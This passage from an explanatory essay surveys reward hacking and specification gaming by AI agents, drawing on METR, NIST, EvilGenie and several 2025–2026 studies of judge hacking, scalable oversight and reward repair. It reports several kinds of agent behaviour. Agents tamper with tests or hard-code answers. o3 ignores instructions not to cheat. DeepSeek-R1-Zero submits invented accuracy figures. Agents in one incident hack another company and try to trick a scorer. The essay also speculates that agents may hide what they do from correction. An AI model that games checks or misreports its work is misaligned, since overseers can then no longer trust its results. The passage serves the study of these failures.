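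On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits did match the user's intention, so part of the gaming may come from misunderstanding. o3 gave the ten answers after it had written the code, and the question may have hinted that something was wrong. The answers show that o3 could recognise the problem when asked, but not that it took the user's intention into account while writing the code.

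*EvilGenie* tests how well language models recognise gaming in other agents' work. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in a folder that also contained the tests. They counted an agent as reward hacking if it wrote test answers into its program or tampered with the tests. Language models then judged the finished programs from Codex and Claude Code. On 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes. There were only 12 known cases, and people did not check every program that the judges passed.

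The other nine problems had faulty or overly narrow tests. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property is a correct answer, but for one input the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. Judges did worse on these nine problems, where GPT-5 had two false positives and two false negatives. The agents also gamed the tests much more often.

| Agent | Reward hacking, clear problems | Reward hacking, faulty tests |
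|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 22.2% |

The 44.4% is four of nine problems. It is also debatable whether a user would object to a program that adds the arbitrary answer a test demands. On the clear problems, another 20.7% of Claude Code's programs used rules of thumb that work only for some inputs, which the researchers count separately as undesirable behaviour.

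Clear instructions often fail to stop o3 from gaming tasks, which suggests that uncertainty about what people want is not the only reason it does so. METR tried four additional instructions on one task, with 20 runs each. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to game the task in most runs. It planned to do so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, which adapted one of METR's tasks and several others, also found that o3 often gamed tasks despite instructions not to.

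Instructions that name the exploit work better. For example, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to decide whether to share the rating link based on how a conversation had gone. Such instructions reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less on the programming problems. In the data-entry setting, telling models to skip any task they could not complete reduced gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%.

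These results are useful for a designer who already knows the loophole, but the researchers point out that designers of real systems usually do not know all the possible exploits. A language model's understanding was also supposed to free designers from having to list them.

Training can lead a model to act against an intent it understands. If a task check accepts an exploit, training strengthens the exploit even when the model, if asked, would have called it cheating, because the model's opinion does not affect the reward.

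False successes make up a larger share of the accepted attempts when real successes are rare, as with the imperfect judge in the earlier calculation. Training on very hard tasks may therefore mostly reinforce the exploit. This fits the finding that gaming increases with difficulty, although models can also learn to game in other ways.

Developers also train models to follow users' wishes. METR suggests that this training may have less influence in its tests because the tests look more like the environments in which models learn to get high scores. A model could then behave well in conversation but game a programming task. METR also says models may treat some tests as puzzles in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

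The models' written reasoning gives some support to this last idea. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. The models often presented the exploit as an efficient way to work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero noticed that a checker never opened the file meant to contain a trained model. It submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures, saying that it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. These explanations may not reflect what produced the behaviour. Some cases are also harder to explain as a misreading of the rules. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes disregard instructions not to cheat even while citing them in their reasoning.

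People in METR's tests earned more money for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who gamed a task the way the models did. A few others cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late. These tests support the first of the four claims in the dispute over GPT-4, that models understand the task, and count most heavily against the last, that a trained agent adopts the goal.

### How often it happens

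There is no single rate at which a model games its tasks. The results for o3 vary by a factor of more than 40.

| Tasks given to o3 | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| METR's general software tasks (HCAST) | 0.7% |
| METR's AI research tasks (RE-Bench) | 30.4% |
| Thaman's standard tasks | 11.8% |
| Thaman's harder tasks | 19.6% |

The RE-Bench figure comes from Gabor and colleagues, and METR tested an early version of o3. o3 gamed every run of one research task. METR suggests that o3 gamed the research tasks more because it could read the whole scoring function in them, though those tasks may also have been harder.

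In Thaman's tests, changing the environment by restricting access to the grader's files and checking each step more strictly reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how often models completed the tasks. Researchers can use staged tests to measure how often a model takes a particular opportunity for gaming and to compare models or training methods fairly, but not to estimate how often users encounter gaming, because the researchers choose how many opportunities to include. Newer models have also replaced most of those in these tests.

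NIST has looked for gaming in the logs of ordinary evaluations, which were not designed to provoke it. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts at Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and at least 0.1% of attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. They found published solutions online or looked up newer versions of the code. On Cybench, NIST traced three such cases to GPT-5 and one to o3, and found none among nine other models.

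These figures include only successful cheating that reviewers noticed. NIST defines cheating broadly, as any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent, because any unintended solution spoils the measurement. Looking up an answer online, for example, could be sensible if nobody has forbidden it. The logs are closer to normal use than a staged test is, but they come from evaluations rather than customers' work.

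Incident reports show that gaming can have consequences outside a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of another company, Hugging Face, and tried to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. A report like this establishes that something happened and may show how, but like the stories in *AI Finds A Way*, it doesn't measure how often such incidents occur.

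Even careful reviewers miss cases of gaming. METR checked a set of runs by a Claude model in two ways, by looking for unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, the transcript review found two more, and the score check found one other. If the methods missed cases independently, the expected total would be about six, so one case may have escaped both. These counts are tiny, and both methods could easily miss the same subtle exploit. A good estimate of how often language-model agents game real work would require a random sample of that work, with people closely checking both flagged and unflagged runs.

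## Specifying objectives for more capable agents

More capable models could reduce or increase specification gaming. A stronger judge recognises more ways of failing a task, but a stronger agent searches more widely for behaviour that the judge gets wrong. If both learned from similar text, they may also share some mistakes.

### What would have to grow faster

In the earlier calculation with independent tries, if an agent searched ten times as widely, its judge had to make a tenth as many mistakes to keep the risk of gaming the same. Gaming falls only if the judge's mistakes shrink by a larger factor than the agent's search grows.

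A more capable agent also completes more tasks properly, which leaves less room for undeserved rewards. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, combines the two effects in a formula. If a is the share of the agent's answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, the judge overstates the agent's accuracy by

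(1 − a) × f − a × m

This cannot exceed 1 − a, so a judge can overrate an agent that is right 90% of the time by at most 10 percentage points. The next table uses invented numbers for a judge that accepts every right answer.

| Situation | Answers that are right | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| Stronger agent, same tasks | 90% | 10% | 1% |
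| Same, but its mistakes are more convincing | 90% | 60% | 6% |
| Stronger agent, harder tasks | 50% | 60% | 38% |

On the same tasks, a smaller share of the stronger agent's rewards is undeserved, even if its mistakes are more convincing. But people give stronger agents harder tasks, and on those tasks the judge has to improve a great deal just to bring that share back to 9%.

### Varying the judge and the agent separately

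Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge, another language model that stayed fixed during training and was given the problem and the agent's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the share of wrong answers that some of the judges accepted before training and after 100 to 150 steps.

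| Judge (billions of parameters) | Smaller agent, before | Smaller agent, after | Larger agent, before | Larger agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 45% | 99% | 56% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 27% | 86% | 36% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 16% | 47% | 22% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 28% | 76% | not tried | not tried |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 27% | 89% | not tried | not tried |

Within each model family, larger judges resisted better. Judges of similar size from different families differed widely, and the size of the agent made no consistent difference.

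The agents learned little mathematics from these rewards. Neither agent gained more than 4 percentage points on new problems with any judge, and with a small OLMo judge the smaller agent's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang instead rewarded the larger agent for matching the correct answer, it gained about 5 points. The smaller agent made no clear gain with either reward. Many of the mistakes the judges accepted looked ordinary. One solution correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it.

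One of Wang's comparisons goes against some researchers' expectation that the judge's lead over the agent matters more than the judge's own ability. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the smaller agent than the 7-billion-parameter one had over the larger agent. Yet the smaller agent needed about 26 training steps to get half of the previously rejected kinds of wrong answer accepted, while the larger agent needed about 90. However, Wang had only 12 combinations of judge and agent, too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

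Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with longer answers to medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of written criteria, and a language model judged which ones an answer met. The researchers measured how often three stronger models all rejected the credit when this judge had newly begun to give it for a criterion. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Agents with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weaker judge.

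Judges that reason before they answer may help too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), agents trained on small reasoning judges gamed their judges less severely than agents trained on non-reasoning judges did, but their true performance still declined as training went on.

Over the range tested, the quality of the judge seems to matter more than the size of the agent. I am cautious about extending this to leading models, which are far larger. Wang also cites earlier work in which agents suddenly began to exploit faulty rewards once they reached a certain level of ability, and an experiment with two small agents could easily miss such a threshold.

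There is less evidence on judges that are clearly weaker than the agent, which is the case that matters most for very capable systems. Wang tried only one judge smaller than its agent, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the agent. According to Wang, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a judge weaker than the agent and found that weakening it further sped up the gaming. In that paper's method, a second model criticises the agent's answer before the judge decides.

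Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often weaker systems could successfully oversee stronger ones. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 10 points out of 11. They considered a chain in which each trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Across a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10.0% of the time in a game about backdoors in code. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. The study modeled contests between overseers and the systems they oversee, and did not measure what happens when an agent trains on a judge's verdicts.

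### Mistakes that fool other judges too

A designer might try to catch an agent's specification gaming by adding a second judge from another company. Zhou tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. The model was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other models judge the incorrect answers.

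| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Three families, all of which must agree | 44% | 55% |

Although the agent had trained only on its own verdicts, its mistakes also became more convincing to every other judge. A panel of three judges would still have accepted more than half of these mistakes. Training directly on the panel's verdicts did not solve the problem either.

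Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right about 80% of the time, and the judge overrated it by around 10 points instead of 74. This fits the formula and suggests that the danger is greatest on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability.

Changing the order of the judge's work helped far more than adding judges. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers even when the prompt told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the agent's. Using this method as the training reward kept that rate at zero.

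But the method relies on a judge that can solve the problem. If a stronger agent finds a correct answer that the judge cannot find, the judge will reject it, so training will tend to hold the agent near the judge's level. The method also needs answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, because two good essays or two working programs may have little in common.

### The dispute over the "Era of Experience"

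David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that future agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. These agents would need rewards from the world, such as exam results, profits or health measurements. No single measurement would make an agent do whatever its user wants, so Silver and Sutton outline a reward that adapts to the user.

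"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, describes a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and produces the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts how the network combines these measurements, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning. Silver has said that such a system would change course if it began to distress people, but also that making it safe would take an enormous amount of research.

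The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan invites specification gaming at both levels. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Feedback does not solve this, because an agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction can gain by pressuring the user to report it. Byrnes also argues that adjusting the mix of measurements does not help if every available mix would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

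A language model would not count shaking a tracker as exercise, so the example is strongest as an objection to rewards that use raw measurements. But a language model that receives only the tracker's data could not distinguish shaking from exercise, and one that also receives camera footage of the user gives the agent something else to manipulate. Byrnes accepts that a reward can contain a learning system, but expects this to change how agents game the reward without stopping them.

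Today, designers usually deal with gaming by watching what an agent does, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work and be very profitable for some time, but to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding what it is doing.

One commenter replied that designers may have to solve specification gaming before agents can become extremely capable, because rewards for ability are also proxies. If a company used a million AI researchers to improve AI, and the researchers learned to write papers that looked good but contained nothing that worked, progress would stop until someone fixed the rewards. That fix might also help with alignment.

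Byrnes answered that people can withhold the reward until they are sure of the result. Someone who wants an agent to earn a billion dollars can wait until the money is in the bank and has stood up to scrutiny. This approach could produce a very useful agent that cares only about its reward, and it would work until the agent could seize control of the reward. Byrnes does not think it would work for alignment research, because experts still disagree about which arguments are correct.

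The commenter thinks that in many fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and is therefore more hopeful about automating alignment research. This is probably the main disagreement between them. Another commenter worries that gaming could be mild enough for AI to automate AI research but too severe for it to automate alignment research.

Tests of language-model agents don't fully support either side. Byrnes tentatively expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 very soon with existing methods. Some later models gamed standard tasks very rarely, but gaming increased again on harder tasks. The same agents also solved many tasks honestly, so an agent can be useful before anyone has fully solved the problem. It is unclear whether this remains true at the extreme levels of ability the commenter had in mind.

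### Repairing a reward where it fails

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents preference-based reward repair (PBRR), which automates much of this cycle of watching and correcting. PBRR starts with a flawed reward that a person has written and a reference policy, an existing policy that behaves acceptably.

In each round, PBRR trains an agent on the current reward and pairs its runs with runs of the reference policy. A person chooses the better run in each pair. PBRR then fits a neural network g to these choices, and the new reward for each step is

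original reward + g

Two extra terms keep g small where the original reward is probably right. One discourages changes to runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The other favours correcting a wrong ranking by lowering the reward for the worse run instead of raising it for the better one. The researchers chose this because most known cases of gaming involve a reward that is too high for some behaviour. Both terms fade over the rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

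A simplified version of an example in the paper shows why this can be quick. Suppose the original reward ranks four options in the order A, B, C, D, but B is truly the best and C is better than A. The agent picks A and the reference policy picks C. The person prefers C, so PBRR lowers the reward for A to below that for C. B now has the highest reward, so the agent finds the best option after a single comparison. But PBRR can also stop too soon. If D were truly the best and B second best, the agent would still move to B and the person would prefer B to C. The reward would already rank B above C, so PBRR would leave it unchanged and not discover D.

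The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues used, and on a puzzle in which an agent can make tomatoes look watered. They compared it with five other methods. Some learned a reward from scratch, and others, like PBRR, corrected the original reward. PBRR matched or beat all five on every task. On all but the traffic task, it had a statistically significant lead over each of them in at least one round. It also did better than its reference policy, and it still worked well when the researchers replaced that policy with an untrained one.

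However, the experiments used simulated preferences instead of real people's. These were generated from the true reward with some random errors, so they were always based on the right goal. On the tomato puzzle, PBRR did worse when the noise was doubled, which meant that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time. PBRR also failed there when it started from a random reward, because it needs an initial reward that is at least partly right. In the insulin task, a repaired reward eventually led to worse behaviour when agents trained on it for much longer than they had during the repair.

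The researchers did not compare PBRR with a language-model judge. The main difference is that a judge must correctly score anything the agent might do, while PBRR needs good judgement only about what the agent has actually learned to do. The person is therefore likely to see any exploit the agent has found. Researchers discovered the hallucination trick in NetHack in much the same way, by watching the agent play. Because g is an additive correction, it can also remove the reward for such a trick, which a potential cannot do.

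PBRR takes more work, since each round involves training an agent and collecting new comparisons. A language model could make the comparisons instead of a person, but then the repair would not correct any mistake that the model shares with the agent.

### Written principles as objectives

Some developers write their objectives in ordinary language and rely on a model to interpret them. Like a one-line prompt for a scorer, this depends on the model understanding the words as the developers meant them, but it covers nearly everything the model does. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document of principles that it uses in training. The previous version was a list of separate principles, while the new one explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some cases where mistakes would be especially serious. Under it, Claude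 should generally put safety first when aims conflict, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because its values might be flawed.

Anthropic argues for giving models reasons because a model that understands why it should do something can apply the idea to situations nobody foresaw, whereas a narrow rule may generalize badly. Nay made a similar argument for standards over rules. One could test the claim directly by training two copies of a model on the same principles, giving reasons to only one, and comparing them in situations the principles do not mention.

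The rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. They compared a model trained on medical questions, using the stronger judge, with the same model before training. When three leading models applied the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When asked for their overall opinion without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

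| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This probably happened because of what the rubrics left out. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. With the stronger judge, overall quality on medical questions fell about half as much as with the weaker one, but the stronger judge still could not enforce criteria missing from the rubrics.

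This supports half of Anthropic's argument. A list of criteria missed things that the judges understood when they considered the whole answer. But the agent had not trained on the judges' overall opinion. If it had, that opinion might have become as unreliable as the rubric. The experiment also had only one training run per setting, and a rubric for a medical question is much narrower than a constitution.

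Understanding the reasons may not be enough. When METR asked o3 about an exploit it had just written, o3 correctly answered that the user would not want the exploit. A written principle affects behaviour only if training rewards the model for following it, and in practice some judge still has to decide when the model has done so.

### What each safeguard addresses

The main design choices guard against different failures, so a designer has to decide which part of the system is least trustworthy.

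| Design choice | Failure it addresses | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Giving advice as a potential | The judge's mistakes change which behaviour is best | Exploits of the task reward remain, and bad advice slows learning |
| An outcome check independent of the judge | The judge's scores rise while real performance does not | Someone has to be able to check the outcome, and the check can have flaws too |
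| Testing combined rewards together | Rewards that seem harmless separately cause harm together | Each combination needs its own training run, and a stronger agent may find more |
| Updating the judge during training | The agent finds a loophole that nobody knew about | New judgements cost money, and the agent may learn to hide |

Some of the clearest evidence supports independent checks. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained an agent with the weaker judge, its score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of the gain, although the judge's scores had kept rising. A designer who watched only those scores would have kept training. The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge: how closely the agent's ordinary answers resembled the ones it gave when it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, this resemblance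 peaked within 100 steps of when the stronger judges rated the agent highest.

Such checks work best when they are not used in training. Eureka used its task metric to select rewards, which made the metric another target for optimization. Holding back a second check until training ends takes more resources but gives a fairer assessment of the finished agent.

Testing rewards together directly addresses misalignment by composition, but designers must also watch what the agent does, since the NetHack agent's success rate looked excellent despite the misalignment. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known tricks an agent will exploit when it trains on a given judge, so that designers can screen judges before training. This should prevent some failed runs, but it cannot cover tricks that nobody has described yet.

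Updating the judge has two less obvious drawbacks. First, a judge can score better on known examples and remain easy to exploit. Wang cites a study of mathematical checkers in which more accurate ones were still open to gaming, especially after further training. Second, as Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design*, a penalty for lying looks the same to an agent as a penalty for getting caught lying. An update that punishes only the lies a judge notices may therefore teach the agent to lie more carefully. Byrnes would like rewards that also depend on what is happening inside the agent, as human social instincts may do, but does not have a finished design.

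These choices also affect one another. A potential relies entirely on the task check, so if agents are later found to fool that check, the designer needs a better one or an additive correction such as PBRR's. When nobody can reliably assess the results of the work, as may be true of some alignment research, there is no sound reward for a potential to preserve and no independent check. The designer then has to rely on the judge, even though its mistakes are hardest to notice in this kind of work.
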